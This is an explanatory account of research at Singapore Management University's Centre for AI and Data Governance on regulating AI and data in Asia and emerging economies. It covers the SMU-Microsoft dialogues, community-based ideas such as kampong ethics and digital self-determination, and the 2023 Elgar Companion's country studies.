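# Singapore Management University's research on regulating AI in Asia and emerging economies

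## The centre and its dialogues on AI governance in Asia, 2019 to 2024

The Centre for AI and Data Governance was a research centre in the law school of Singapore Management University (SMU). Its staff, most of them lawyers, studied how states and firms should control artificial intelligence and the data it relies on, with an emphasis on Singapore and the Asia-Pacific. The work continues at the university's Centre for Digital Law. Several of the centre's researchers doubted whether rules and ethical principles from Europe and the United States suit the countries that import them. They explored this question in a series of dialogues among Asian scholars, in proposals for community-based ethics, and in a 2023 book, the *Elgar Companion to Regulating AI and Big Data in Emerging Economies* (the Companion).

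Some terms recur in this work. Emerging economies are countries that are growing but have lower incomes or less industry, and they mostly use AI developed elsewhere. The Global South is a loose political term for poorer and formerly colonised countries, a group that overlaps only partly with the emerging economies. Soft law is official guidance that governments expect states or firms to follow but that courts do not enforce. Under self-regulation, the firms that make or use AI control it themselves, usually through ethical principles without legal penalties. Risk-based regulation sets stricter rules for more dangerous uses of AI.

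### Founding, money and directors

SMU launched the centre on 24 September 2018 with a S$4.5 million grant from two state bodies, the National Research Foundation and the Infocomm Media Development Authority. According to SMU (2018), the law school won the grant in a competition among Singaporean institutions, and the centre was to support a new government council on the ethical use of AI. Its eight founding projects ranged from driverless vehicles to intellectual property, but none was about emerging economies.

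The government regarded the centre as part of its own policy. At a meeting in January 2020, Yeong Zee Kin, deputy commissioner of Singapore's data protection regulator, said it was too early for legislation. He listed what the state had done instead: the advisory council, a Model AI Governance Framework for firms, and the centre itself. The list appears in *Asian Dialogue on AI Governance*, SMU's report of the meeting.

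Goh Yihan, the dean of law, was the first director. Mark Findlay, a law professor who had been a deputy director from the start, succeeded him in 2020. Lee's *Centre for AI and Data Governance Change of Directorship* dates the handover to 1 January, but Goh wrote in SMU's *CAIDG Newsletter* (2020) that he handed over on 1 April. April is the safer date because Goh was describing his own departure a few months after it happened. Jason Grant Allen, a technology lawyer, took over on 1 January 2023, and Findlay stayed on as a research fellow until the end of that year.

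In 2024 the university merged the centre with its Centre for Computational Law to form the Centre for Digital Law, which Allen directs. SMU's law school yearbook gives only the year of the merger, but it credits a late November forum to the centre under its old name, so the merger probably took effect late in the year.

### The first roundtable

The SMU-Microsoft Asian Dialogues on AI Governance were the centre's main regional project, and Microsoft paid for them. SMU has given both 2019 and 2020 as their starting year. According to the newsletter, staff planned the series in 2019 and held the first roundtable in January 2020.

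The organisers started the series because no Asia-wide forum on AI governance existed. Jane Loo, a researcher at the centre, told Ang in *Amplifying the Asian perspectives on AI governance* that the EU, the United Kingdom, the United States and China dominated the field and that Asian voices were missing from it. The dialogues were meant to make the region's rules more coherent where possible, and to identify where views and capacities differed.

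SMU's project page names seven academic partners: the Australian National University, the Centre for Communication Governance at National Law University Delhi, Hong Kong University, Peking University, Tsinghua University, Seoul National University and the University of Tokyo. The list is strong but lopsided. Two of the seven are in mainland China, which Loo counted among the dominant powers, and SMU was the only Southeast Asian university involved. Of the countries listed, only India clearly fits the definition of an emerging economy as a place that mostly uses other people's AI.

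At the first roundtable, Smitha Prasad, of the Delhi centre in India, raised an objection that shows what a wider membership might have added. She said that models of AI governance rely too heavily on the idea of a competent regulator. Many countries have no data protection authority, or none with the skills to apply such principles to AI. Her objection is about capacity, so it would hold whatever a country's values were. Within India, she said, some states were already discussing facial recognition for surveillance while others had yet to digitise fully.

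Findlay's objection was about values. He suggested that an Asian approach might differ vastly from a rights-based Western one, and that people need rules in a language they can identify with. Warren Chik, the centre's deputy director, gave the example of Singapore's data protection law, which is based on managing data for economic growth while keeping security and trust, whereas the EU's is based on human rights. Yet Findlay closed the day by asking how researchers could make "Asianness" a useful device without tokenism or unhelpful stereotypes.

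### Four responses to COVID-19

On 9 October 2020 the centre held a webinar with the Seoul and Tokyo universities on how China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore had used data against COVID-19. Their approaches had little in common. Yong Lim of Seoul National University said South Korea had amended laws dating from an earlier epidemic, MERS, and so avoided ad hoc emergency powers. Arisa Ema of the University of Tokyo said schools and other facilities in Japan had closed although no law required them to. China made people show a health code on their phones to enter buildings and travel. Singapore combined a Bluetooth tracing app, TraceTogether, with QR codes scanned at building entrances, and the public adopted the codes much more readily than the app.

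Lim put uptake of Japan's tracing app, COCOA, at 6% and of Singapore's at 16%, both far below what he thought an app needed to be effective. Findlay replied that even in Germany, where he put uptake at 85% of the population, the app kept breaking down. The speakers gave these figures in conversation, and the German one is implausibly high for a voluntary app. The low uptake in Japan and Singapore is some evidence against the stereotype that Asian publics hand over their data when the state asks. Ema thought that distrust of the authorities, a wish for privacy and fear of stigma could all have kept people away from COCOA, even though it was designed to be anonymous.

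The sharpest disagreement was over central databases. Yi Zeng, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, defended them, arguing that people know to hold the government responsible if a central system is breached. He said Chinese citizens shared their data willingly because the state had shown that it could keep them safe, and that officials tested measures and adjusted them in response to public feedback. If a system could not be fully "ethical", he thought the next best thing was to keep its data secure.

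Findlay doubted that any state keeps a central database for a single purpose, and he thought it was a problem that governments asked for trust without proper accountability. He also denied that protection from the virus required giving up privacy, arguing that nothing showed that privacy-respecting apps such as Germany's worked less well. This argument is weak because he had just said that there was no clear evidence that tracing apps curbed the virus at all, so the lack of evidence for a difference between two kinds of app proves little.

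On the main point, though, Zeng himself gave an example that supports Findlay. Officials in Hangzhou, the first city to pilot the health code, had considered turning it into a lasting health record that would track sleep, smoking and drinking and pass the data to companies and institutions. The city backed down after residents objected strongly, but a public backlash is a poor substitute for a legal limit because it depends on people finding out in time.

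Several speakers attributed all this to culture, citing peer pressure in Japan and a sense of self in China that rests on ties to others. Findlay warned that culture is a "slippery" concept. He said that Singapore mixes East and West, and that its lockdown had discriminated by age, not by any cultural trait. But he had earlier called Singaporeans' views of the two tracing tools deeply rooted in culture. His warning is still sound, because only one or two professors spoke for each country and nobody presented a survey. Sangchul Park of Seoul National University pointed out that Singapore had chosen Bluetooth over location data for the same privacy reasons as many European countries, which is hard to reconcile with a single Asian attitude.

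### Whether Asia should follow the EU

At the next webinar, on 26 August 2021, Juha Heikkilä, the European Commission's adviser on AI, explained the AI Act, which the Commission had proposed on 21 April. SMU's *The Future of AI Regulation* (2021) records his outline and the debate that followed.

The proposal regulated uses of AI and left the technology as such alone. It sorted them into a pyramid:

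- Uses with little or no risk, at the base, faced no restrictions.
- Uses with some risk carried duties of transparency, such as giving people information about the system.
- High-risk uses were lawful only if the system met set requirements and passed a conformity assessment before it went on the market. This level covered safety components of products such as medical devices, and also systems in listed fields, among them education, hiring, public benefits, policing and border control.
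- Four uses were off limits: subliminal manipulation that causes harm, the exploitation of children or mentally disabled people, general-purpose social scoring, and remote biometric identification by police in public places, with exceptions for cases such as terrorism.

Providers of a high-risk system had to use good data, keep records, allow for human oversight, and show that the system was accurate and secure. They would then attach the CE mark, which shows that a product complies with EU rules, and keep monitoring the system in use.

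Findlay largely agreed with the classification but said that two of the four forbidden uses were common in Asia. He asked Heikkilä whether a law that relies so much on rights could be marketed worldwide as best practice, even in places where individual rights are less recognised or rank below communal responsibility. Heikkilä answered that the Commission had to act in line with European values and law, and that the Act's principles, including respect for fundamental rights, also appear in the United Nations Charter. He added that critics had attacked the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, for hindering innovation until the Cambridge Analytica scandal over Facebook users' data changed attitudes.

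The appeal to the Charter answers the charge that the values are merely European, but not the practical question of whether the law would work where people seldom assert such rights. Lim came closer to addressing that question. He thought risk-based regulation might well be the best choice in some circumstances, since it directs effort to the worst dangers and spares everyone else. But he thought it would need clear goals, agreement among the interested parties on the trade-offs, regulators who can judge how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, and a public and politicians who can tolerate some bad outcomes.

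Lim thought AI met these conditions poorly, because regulators and developers were unsure where the technology was heading and institutions lacked the experience to assess it. Fixed categories would also cause disputes over how to classify particular systems. He cautioned against taking reassurance from the GDPR, which built on long experience of enforcing privacy law and on rights that individuals and civil society actually invoke. Lim acknowledged that some of his points might not apply directly to the EU's draft. They apply more strongly to a country that would copy the draft without an experienced regulator, the kind of country Prasad had described the year before. Lim advised applying existing laws as far as possible and strengthening the agencies that already enforce them.

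Self-regulation, the usual alternative, also means different things in different places. Lim explained that in South Korea it includes "administrative guidance", in which officials regularly steer firms through advice and dialogue without explicit statutory authority. Zeng described informal "tea meetings" between the Chinese government and interested parties. A European reader who sees "voluntary" in an Asian policy document may therefore underestimate how much the state is involved.

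Much of the EU's scheme depended on technical standards, which specify in detail how developers can comply, so it matters who writes them. Zeng complained that working groups lack a balance of ideas from different regions, and that standards bodies often ask countries to agree to finished texts they did not help write, which he called "a horrible process". Ansgar Koene, of the accounting firm Ernst & Young, who also chaired a standards group on algorithmic bias, replied that the bodies are open to everyone and that standards prescribe a process for documenting decisions and do not define what is fair. But he conceded that AI standardisation was still "very much a Global North affair", in which technology leaders drove the discussion and the people affected went largely unheard. This supports most of Zeng's complaint, because open membership does little for a country that cannot spare experts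 to attend.

Marcus Bartley Johns, Microsoft's regional director for government affairs, pointed out that Asia has no supranational body that could write and enforce an Asian AI Act. He hoped for coherence through looser cooperation, like that of the region's privacy regulators, who meet and share information although their laws differ. Southeast Asia has since taken roughly that approach. In February 2024 the regional bloc ASEAN issued a guide to AI governance and ethics, which Trajano (2025) notes is nonbinding. National governments can still legislate alone, and in December 2025 Vietnam became the first in Southeast Asia to do so, according to Fulcrum's *What Is Shaping Artificial Intelligence (AI) Governance Policies in Southeast Asia*.

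### The workshops of 2023 and 2024

When travel resumed, the dialogues moved from whether to regulate AI to how to apply particular principles. The first workshop, in Singapore in April 2023, dealt with accountability in smart cities, where private firms often run public services that rely on mass data collection. Participants asked who is accountable to whom when a system built for one purpose comes to be used for another, a concern that Hangzhou had also raised. In November 2023 the centre and the University of Auckland held a workshop on transparency, where participants worked through two fictional cases, one from the gig economy and one from healthcare. The Delhi centre co-hosted the third workshop, on fairness, in March 2024.

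A fourth workshop followed at Seoul National University on 25 and 26 September 2024, according to SMU's *Operationalising AI Governance*. It covered standards, on which Zeng and Koene had differed three years earlier. The centre had promised a report on the workshops' preliminary findings by the end of 2024, but as of December 2026 none seems to be public. This leaves a gap, because the accounts of the workshops list topics but include almost nothing about what the participants concluded or where they disagreed.

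### Microsoft's part

Microsoft took part as well as providing funding. Microsoft's Bartley Johns gave the industry view on the opening panel in January 2020 and was a panellist again in August 2021. The organisers shared the first list of themes with the company and the academic partners, though the centre led the drafting. Two Microsoft employees were among the 16 members of the centre's founding expert panel, and one of them, Antony Cook, later sat on the law school's advisory board.

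No source suggests that Microsoft shaped any conclusion. Bartley Johns praised the EU's consultation process and said that Asia could learn from its risk-based framework; he did not argue against regulation. However, Microsoft's interests overlapped with the dialogues' stated aim of greater coherence, because a company that sells the same services across a dozen jurisdictions gains from similar rules in all of them.

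The funding matters most for the claim that the dialogues represent Asian views. An American company took part in both the 2020 roundtable and the 2021 webinar, but neither panel included a trade union, a consumer group or anyone speaking for the people whose data the systems use. Findlay noticed this absence, and in 2021 he asked the other speakers to consider the position of the data subject. The dialogues recorded the views of legal and technical scholars at leading universities, mostly in rich countries or China, and of regulators and one large supplier.

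## Community-based alternatives to imported AI ethics, 2021 to 2024

In June 2021, two months before the webinar on the EU's draft AI Act, the centre started a programme called AI in Community. Findlay complained at the launch that much earlier work on ethical AI had "missed the mark" on what people think is important, according to Singapore Management University's *SMU's Centre for AI and Data Governance launches new research* (2021). The programme aimed to place AI inside communities, so that people could see what it does and have a say in the data it produces. Its five strands were kampong ethics, smart cities, digital self-determination, open finance and "positive surveillance". In a slide presentation, *CAIDG's World-First in Researching AI and Big Data Regulation*, Findlay wrote that the programme's model was Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI in California.

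### Digital self-determination

Digital self-determination is the ability of people and communities to influence how others access and use data about them. The centre's founding text on it is *The Paths to Digital Self-Determination* (2021), by Findlay and Nydia Remolina, a law scholar at SMU. In the abstract, they ask whether people can still determine themselves in a society that runs on data. They think the answer requires a new idea of the "self", because people who favour self-determination want very different things. Some treat data as property that an individual can sell, while others want communities to have access to data and benefit from it.

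Findlay leaned towards a communal view of digital self-determination. *12 FAQs on Digital Self-Determination* (2022) starts from the idea that data are essentially messages between people. A record of a phone call, for example, concerns both callers, so neither is its natural owner. The "self" is then a person within a "data community", the group among whom the data circulate.

He objects to consent on practical grounds. People cannot withhold data if they do not know what happens to it, and many data protection laws help only those who take the first step themselves. Zhang (2022) records in *Executive Summary for Workshop 2 of CAIDG's Studio for Digital Self-Determination* that participants at a 2022 workshop held by the centre added that clicking on terms and conditions hardly shows that anyone has understood them. In *Operationalizing digital self-determination* (2024), data governance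 researcher Stefaan Verhulst also objects that consent forms address individuals, although organisations combine datasets in ways that affect whole groups.

Findlay argues that when people claim data as property, or states claim sovereignty over it, access becomes a contest and the parties lose sight of their mutual interests. He wants data to move more freely than owners would allow, on terms that the people concerned help to set. Digital self-determination is therefore not a stricter form of privacy, and Findlay expects it to help data markets.

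In *Driving Digital Self-determination*, Findlay turns the idea into eight "drivers", which amount to a procedure:

1. The organisations with the most power over the data identify everyone with an interest in them and keep a register of those people.
2. They tell these people what data they hold and how they mean to use them, and log that they have done so.
3. The parties agree on how to communicate, down to contact persons and reply times, and negotiate what each will offer. A company might explain its uses of the data, and a customer might in return confirm that the data are correct and allow further uses.
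4. They can appoint a data steward to check that the powerful parties comply, and they settle disputes by sharing information and compromising.

Findlay calls a setting that works this way a safe data space. Users would be able to move their data from one provider to another, which is known as data portability, and would also influence how each holder manages the data. But he accepts that in some cases the process may only tell people where their data are.

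Findlay describes the scheme as "constitutional self-regulation", in which the parties agree on rules among themselves. The strongest party keeps the register but is not obliged to start one. Findlay wants a state regulator to monitor the parties and step in if necessary, but specifies no penalties.

He tries to reassure firms about the cost by comparing the scheme to compulsory licensing of patents, which he says invigorated markets after some initial losses. This comparison weakens his case, because compulsory licensing lets others use an invention whether or not the patent holder agrees, so its success would be an argument for compulsion. He also warns that outside regulation will proliferate if firms do not cooperate, but this will worry them only where the regulator is credible.

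Zhang, Ong and Findlay wrote the Companion chapter "Digital self-determination: an alternative paradigm for emerging economies". Zhang's related workshop summary suggests that, to adapt digital self-determination to these economies, people would first need to learn what their data are worth. It reports that only about 40% of people in the Asia-Pacific have access to finance and that many small-business owners in Indonesia have a rudimentary grasp of financial risk. Because the scheme is an agreement and not a law, it could cross borders without the countries first settling what "privacy" means.

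That is attractive for a country with no data protection authority, the gap Prasad pointed out in 2020. But such a country also lacks the regulator that is supposed to step in when the voluntary arrangement fails, and people who know little about their data are badly placed to negotiate over it.

### Kampong ethics

Findlay and Willow Wong, a researcher at the centre, applied similar thinking to AI ethics as a whole. *Kampong Ethics* (2022) takes its title from the Malay word for village, which Singaporeans use in the phrase "kampong spirit" to mean solidarity among neighbours. Its abstract adopts the view of Roger Cotterrell, a sociologist of law, that a community consists of social relationships of trust. A community need not be a place, and the centre's examples include industrial and commercial communities.

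The next step is to locate AI within these relationships, as Findlay and Wong had already done in *Trust and Regulation* (2021). The community would then help decide how to design and regulate the technology. Findlay explained why in a November 2021 talk at IEAI, an AI ethics institute at the Technical University of Munich. He said that ethics written from the top down has too little effect on how developers build and deploy AI because it does not rest on a shared understanding of priorities.

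Findlay and Wong conclude that no universal framework, "often imported from the Western knowledge sphere", can serve communities with different priorities. They define the "Asian" way of making decisions as whichever one creates and maintains shared trust in the community concerned, and they offer no Asian framework as a replacement. With this definition, they answer Findlay's 2020 question of how to use "Asianness" without stereotypes, because two Asian communities can decide in completely different ways and both ways count as Asian.

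The drawback is that "Asian" no longer distinguishes this approach, since a Norwegian village that governed its AI by consensus would also qualify. The approach becomes a general and rather universal theory of community governance, because it makes trust the test everywhere.

Trust alone is a poor test of an AI system. People may trust a system because it treats them well or because they do not know what it does. Findlay concedes in *Driving Digital Self-determination* that openness about data use may at first damage trust, so a community that judged AI only by trust would have a reason to prefer secrecy. He avoids this problem for data by making openness the first requirement of a safe data space. But a requirement that applies regardless of what a community trusts is a universal principle, of the kind that kampong ethics was meant to replace.

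The centre looked for a way to apply community ethics in audits, which check how an AI system behaves. In *Auditing AI for Whom?*, Zhang, Shanmugam and colleagues (2024) proposed community-centred audits and discussed the idea at a roundtable with Singaporean experts in AI, AI governance or auditing. The experts foresaw difficulties, such as persuading local technology companies to accept audits, but were optimistic overall.

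The proposal rests on the claim that Asian cultures put collective ideas of benefit and harm first, whereas Western rules tend to focus on individual rights. This is surprising because Wong co-wrote the proposal, and she and Findlay had earlier avoided such a fixed picture of Asia. It is also odd to ask only experts whether communities can take part in audits. *Beyond Bias Detection*, a later study of non-experts as auditors of public-sector AI, notes that little is known about how they would carry out audits.

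### Wise cities and neighbourhood stories

The centre applied its ideas to smart cities. In *Reflection on Wise Cities and AI in Community*, Findlay and Ong (2022) objected that smart-city projects concentrate on technology and neglect social ties. They took the term "wise city" from environmental planning, where it means a city that draws on its history, its ecology and what residents know from living there. They argued that sensor data is produced instantly and reflects little local history, so decisions based on it could erase centuries of culture.

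As a remedy, Findlay and Ong proposed that residents share stories about their neighbourhoods. AI tools designed for the community would help to curate these stories and make them part of the knowledge used to run the city. The paper is a four-page sketch without a pilot, and they do not explain how a planner deciding where to put a road would weigh a story about an old market against traffic data.

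They acknowledged that neighbours might find their views superfluous "or, worse, hypocritical", because they came from a well-to-do country that is arguably already a successful smart city. They replied that they did not oppose the growth of developing nations and that a return to the community had a value beyond development. This may answer the charge of hypocrisy, but it does not show that the advice is useful. They cited a report that booming cities in the region struggle to provide decent housing, electricity, water and transport. A mayor there could reasonably ask why money and attention should go to storytelling when the city also needs water pipes.

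Findlay and Ong deny wanting to "rewind history", and they imagine communities that are open to the world. Physical kampongs (villages) are now rare in Singapore, but they think the kampong spirit has arguably survived. Their evidence is a wave of nostalgia since the country's fiftieth birthday, and they take the global popularity of the Netflix drama *Squid Game* as a sign that the longing for a simpler past is not just Singaporean. This evidence is thin, because nostalgia shows what people like to remember. They also do not discuss who had little say in the old villages or who would choose between conflicting stories today.

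Findlay takes conflict more seriously in his plan for digital self-determination. He expects disputes and thinks they can strengthen social bonds if the parties talk them through. Discussion works better for misunderstandings than for real clashes of interest, such as when a majority wants cameras that mostly watch a minority. Chew Han Ei, of Singapore's Institute of Policy Studies, warns in *AI's Real Inequality Risk* that differences in how far people can trust digital systems can entrench inequality in Southeast Asia. An arrangement that depends on trust may therefore leave out the people who have the most reason to distrust these systems.

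### Who controls a smart city's data

Berenika Drazewska, who worked with Findlay on smart cities, was more concerned with power. In an opinion article, *Smart cities should be people-centric, but is that really the case?* (2023), she criticised three top-down projects. Sidewalk Labs' Quayside in Toronto failed after its developers disregarded residents' worries about data. Forest City in Malaysia, built for wealthy foreigners, was less than 5% occupied. Residents of New Songdo, South Korea, reported loneliness.

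Drazewska concluded that ignoring people's needs "spells doom" for the digital transformation of cities. Her examples do not quite establish this, since she also blamed government resistance and pandemic travel restrictions for Forest City's empty buildings. Technology companies extract large amounts of data from residents and profit from it, and she wanted these companies to be more accountable. That complaint does not depend on whether the projects failed.

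Her Companion chapter, "Private-public data governance in Indonesia's smart cities: promises and pitfalls", applies this concern to an emerging economy. Since then, according to LIRNEasia's *Country report for Indonesia* (2025), the country has moved from scattered ministry initiatives to a more coordinated national framework, which adds to constitutional guarantees of access to information and protection of personal data. Yet *Privacy Loss and Digital Surveillance in Smart City Governance* (Tazkiya, Humairo and colleagues, 2026) studies accounts of lost privacy among residents of Bandung. These accounts give some support to Findlay's view that formal rights are not enough, though they do not show that a voluntary agreement would have protected the residents better.

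Drazewska and Findlay then wrote a report on the wider region, *Mass Data Sharing in Smart Cities*, which they presented in Singapore in March 2024. The Konrad Adenauer Foundation, a German political foundation, published it with the centre. The project began as a study of Southeast Asian smart cities, and the report uses case studies from health, education and government information. Drazewska and Findlay say they examined how public and private bodies share data in "certain smart cities" and "speculated on and selectively exposed" the resulting problems. This method can show that a problem exists but not how common it is.

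The International Network on Digital Self-Determination summarises the findings, though it promotes the concept and is therefore a sympathetic reviewer. During the pandemic, authorities merged large public and private data stores to trace people's movements. They did not dismantle the surveillance afterwards, and some health and education services built on it. Data merging has continued in "super-apps", which bundle many public services and often run on private technology. Residents who want the services have little real choice about giving up their data, and often no effective firewall restricts their use to one purpose.

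The proposed model would change how health data are handled. For example, a resident might book a clinic visit through a super-app and enter her symptoms. The company that runs the app stores them, and the city's health agency receives a copy. Later, the company might want to use the records to develop a product, and the agency might want to combine them with school records. At present, she may never learn of either plan.

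Findlay's procedure would give her a say at three points. When she enters the data, the company would have to tell her what it keeps and why. Before the company or the agency reused her records, it would have to include her in the register, explain the new purpose and negotiate with her or her community. Afterwards, a data steward could check whether both had kept to the agreement, and she could raise a dispute.

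She would still need the clinic, so she could hardly walk away from the negotiation. If the company refused to negotiate, she would have no remedy under the voluntary code and would have to rely on the state. But the state also uses her data here, and Findlay has doubts about state databases, so it would be awkward for the state to judge the dispute unless the regulator is independent of the agency.

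Drazewska and Findlay say that their "trusted data spaces" can deliver the benefits of data sharing without compromising any stakeholder's interests. This seems to conflict with Findlay's expectation that firms which exploit data disrespectfully may resist. A company that profits from secretly reusing data stands to lose from the plan, so the plan would need a way to make it comply.

Wray (2023), in *Cities should mandate access to private sector data for public good*, described a report from a Hamburg programme that urged European cities to use their legislative and bargaining power to make companies share data in the public interest. Such compulsion would give cities more data but not necessarily give residents more control, so it would add only the enforcement that Findlay's scheme lacks.

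### Trials and later assessments

The closest thing to a trial was the centre's studio on open finance, a practice in which financial institutions share customers' data with other providers. Banks, fintech firms and regulators from Singapore and Switzerland discussed how digital self-determination might work in their industry. According to the list of participants in Zhang (2021), *Executive Summary for Workshop 1 of CAIDG's Studio for Digital Self-Determination*, the centre invited no ordinary customers. The centre planned three sessions, and its closing video covered two.

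The organisers asked participants to set aside their usual ideas about data, but Zhang noted a return to conventional thinking when data protection law came up. One participant understood the concept as the ability to obtain and use a copy of one's data, which is close to the portability that Findlay wanted to go beyond. Participants at the second workshop said digital platforms needed more regulation but disagreed about who should take the lead. Zhang wrote that there might be "a long way to go" before the idea entered mainstream discussion.

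The international network has since published "use cases" on migration, disability, tourism, education, mobile money and open finance. *New Use Case Digital Self-Determination and Open Finance* offers guidance but no measured results. It proposes that financial institutions appoint data stewards from their own staff, who would be in a weak position to police their employer. Findlay, by contrast, wanted all parties to agree on the steward.

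As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a trial measuring whether digital self-determination gives people more control over their data. Verhulst, one of its main advocates, wrote that its study and practice "remain in its infancy" and that researchers still had to find out what works. In a more recent comparison with other approaches, Marcucci and Verhulst present it as a complement to existing models that builds on consent and control. Their position is more cautious than Findlay's attempt to move away from rights and ownership, and it gives the idea a smaller role in countries that lack those protections.

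## The 2023 Companion and its country studies

While the centre was developing kampong ethics and digital self-determination, three of its researchers were also editing a book with authors from several continents. Findlay and colleagues published the Companion in December 2023. It runs to 284 pages, with 25 contributors, and its stated aim is to highlight the regulatory needs of emerging economies and to amplify voices that scholarship on AI regulation has neglected. Its eleven chapters fall into four parts:

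- "Regulatory flows" is about how rules and technology move between countries. Li, Schütte and Sankari (2023), in *The ongoing AI-regulation debate in the EU*, ask whether the AI Act will spread beyond Europe. The other chapters are a general one on ethical AI and Drazewska's on Indonesian smart cities.
- "Self-regulation and AI ethics" has chapters on Russia, Malaysia and the African ethic of Ubuntu.
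- "Contextual regulation" pairs a study of culture in Macao with the editors' own chapter on digital self-determination.
- "Regulatory devices" covers Latin America, with two chapters on Brazil and one on the region.

### The editors' case

The editors, Findlay, Ong and Zhang, wrote the introduction, a set of reflections for each part, and the conclusion. In the book's abstract they take the viewpoint of "recipient economies", societies that depend on technology from elsewhere. The publisher promises solutions from perspectives "beyond the interests of techno-colonialism". Techno-colonialism is the claim that foreign control of technology, data and rules repeats the dependence that colonial rule created. A few months earlier, in the abstract of *AI and big data*, Findlay, Seah and Wong (2023) had similarly described global technology companies as having "colonised data access".

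The practical case for treating recipient countries separately is that they have less leverage over AI developers. A state that is home to developers can question their engineers and fine the developers, though it has to weigh any loss to its own industry. A state that buys the finished system had no part in choosing the training data, and the supplier may leave if the state's rules are demanding. This is a good reason to expect different enforcement problems, but a weaker reason to think that citizens need different protections, because a hiring system that rejects applicants for their race wrongs them equally in Brazil and Belgium.

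People can accept the point about dependence without the colonial vocabulary. The Tony Blair Institute's *How Leaders in the Global South Can Devise AI Regulation* is much more enthusiastic about AI, but it also recommends that governments study how risks appear locally and tackle "power asymmetries". It calls for the resulting rules to be globally aligned as well as locally relevant.

The editors titled their conclusion "reflecting on the 'new' North/South". The old division is based on wealth and colonial history. Given the editors' emphasis on dependence, the new one probably separates those who make and control technology from those who receive it. That would explain the otherwise odd choice of Russia, a former imperial power, and Macao, one of the richest territories in the world per person, as cases, because a powerful or rich place can still rely on others for its technology.

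The contributors do not all start from the editors' premises. The abstract of the general chapter on ethical AI, *Challenges and opportunities of ethical AI and digital technology use* (Sarma, Senaratne and Matheus, 2023), describes the EU's data protection law and proposed AI Act as efforts to combat unethical uses of data and AI, and suggests that southern economies may need their own legislation. It offers recommendations for a legislative framework and does not complain about colonialism.

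### How Russian companies came to write their own rules

The study of Russia, *The challenges of industry self-regulation of AI in emerging economies* (Papyshev and Yarime, 2023), examines self-regulation, which many governments favour because it lets them balance innovation and safety flexibly. It draws on fieldwork in the country in 2021 and 2022. Their related article, *The limitation of ethics-based approaches to regulating artificial intelligence* (2022), uses 50 interviews with policymakers, company representatives and academics to explain how the Russian rules came about.

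The Russian government wanted to protect the local IT sector against sanctions, partly by lifting regulatory barriers for Russian companies. The largest of these companies had a strong influence on AI policy. They saw a chance to escape oversight and got concrete regulatory measures removed from the policy. This left a set of unenforceable ethical principles that the industry applies to itself.

Papyshev and Yarime call this a "regulatory gift" from the state to the industry. The government gave it on purpose, believing that putting local innovation ahead of consumer protection would benefit the public. Papyshev and Yarime see a risk of ethics washing, in which companies cite principles to look responsible without changing what they do.

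In the Companion chapter, they list five obstacles to self-regulation:

- The government needs more technical expertise.
- Civil liberties are lacking.
- The public and private sectors are interwoven.
- Companies have little motivation to develop AI ethically.
- The state protects the local IT industry.

The obstacles plausibly reinforce one another. A voluntary promise can constrain a company if journalists can expose a company that breaks it, or if customers can go elsewhere. Neither check works well when criticism is dangerous and the state is the company's partner.

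Papyshev and Yarime base their recommendations on the ways governments limit regulatory capture, in which an industry bends its regulator to its own interests. They recommend a better balance among competing interest groups, reform of the institutions in which regulators work, and outside checks on the regulatory process. These remedies suit capture better than they suit cases where a government relaxed its rules deliberately, because such a government has little reason to invite critics in. Outside checks also need civil liberties that Russia lacks. The advice is more useful to a country where courts and the press are still independent.

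Russia is also unusual among the book's cases because it has its own large technology companies. In a country that imports most of its AI, self-regulation would leave the rules to foreign suppliers, and the government would have less reason to be lenient with them. The study also points to a problem with the editors' chapter, which recommends a largely voluntary scheme with a state regulator that steps in if needed. That regulator is unlikely to act where officials and companies are as close as they are in Russia.

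Russian policy has moved somewhat since the fieldwork. Buryaga, Djuzhoma and Artemenko (2025) report in *Shaping Artificial Intelligence Regulatory* that a draft law with a risk-based approach was under discussion. They favour gradual steps, to avoid imposing rigid barriers too early.

### Whose values?

Three chapters address the values behind regulation. Beatrice Okyere-Manu considers the place of Ubuntu in the global discussion of AI and big data. Ubuntu is an African ethic in which people become persons through their relationships with others. It draws attention to harms that a focus on the individual can miss. Suppose a lender's system scores people partly by their friends' debts. Even if every score were accurate and every borrower had consented, the system would give people a reason to drop friends who fall into financial trouble, which is a harm in itself on a relational view.

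Ubuntu resembles kampong ethics but does not rest on trust alone. It also includes a view of what people owe one another, so people can use it to condemn a system that a community trusts. Both raise the usual worry about communal ethics, which is that a group prizing harmony may pressure members who dissent.

Jaspal Kaur Sadhu Singh examines which values an AI ethical framework should contain in a developing nation, using Malaysia as the case. Findlay and Wong wanted communities to decide, while Singh considers a framework for a whole country. Companies would find one national framework easier to follow than many local ones. But Malaysia has several large ethnic and religious communities, so somebody must decide whose values count as national. The values must also become enforced duties, or the framework will have the same weakness as Russia's principles.

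Sara Migliorini and Rostam Neuwirth address culture directly by examining Macao's experience. Macao was under Portuguese rule until 1999 and is now a special administrative region of China, so it is a promising place to study how law of European origin works in a largely Chinese society. It offers less evidence about rules written for AI, since Cortés and Rôlo (2025), in *TMT 2025*, found no AI-specific legislation there, leaving AI to general laws such as those on personal data and cybersecurity.

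Someone interested in culture can still favor global rules. In remarks reported by Macao News, Neuwirth called for "a race towards the global regulation of AI" instead of the present race among states. He also thought that people with a financial stake in AI drive much of the debate and that their interests may differ from the public's. Findlay's earlier warning about the concept of culture applies especially to governments, which can defend almost any restriction as cultural.

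### Two diagnoses of Brazil

The two chapters on Brazil examine different sources of danger. Clara Iglesias Keller and João Carlos Magalhães study the debate on AI regulation during democratic erosion, the gradual weakening of elections, courts and other checks on power. Their subtitle names the "context, imaginaries and voices" of that debate, where imaginaries are the shared pictures of the future that people attach to a technology. This approach draws attention to who helps make a law and what they expect AI to do, as well as to the law's text.

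*Regulating Artificial Intelligence in Brazil* (Figueira, Garrote and Zanatta, 2024) traces the country's AI legislation to Bill 21/2020, which Congressman Eduardo Bismarck introduced in February 2020. Bismarck drew on principles from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and wanted to prepare public services and workers for AI. In 2021 Luisa Canziani took charge of the bill in committee. She invited universities and business lobby groups to hearings, and the emphasis moved to legal certainty, investment and minimal regulation. Her version left the definition of banned and high-risk AI to later rules or to self-regulation.

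The Senate then slowed the bill down. In March 2022 it set up a commission of 18 jurists to hear experts and draft an alternative. The commission included data protection officials, professors and directors of independent research centres, but no Black or Indigenous members. Campaigners objected, and the public hearings were more diverse.

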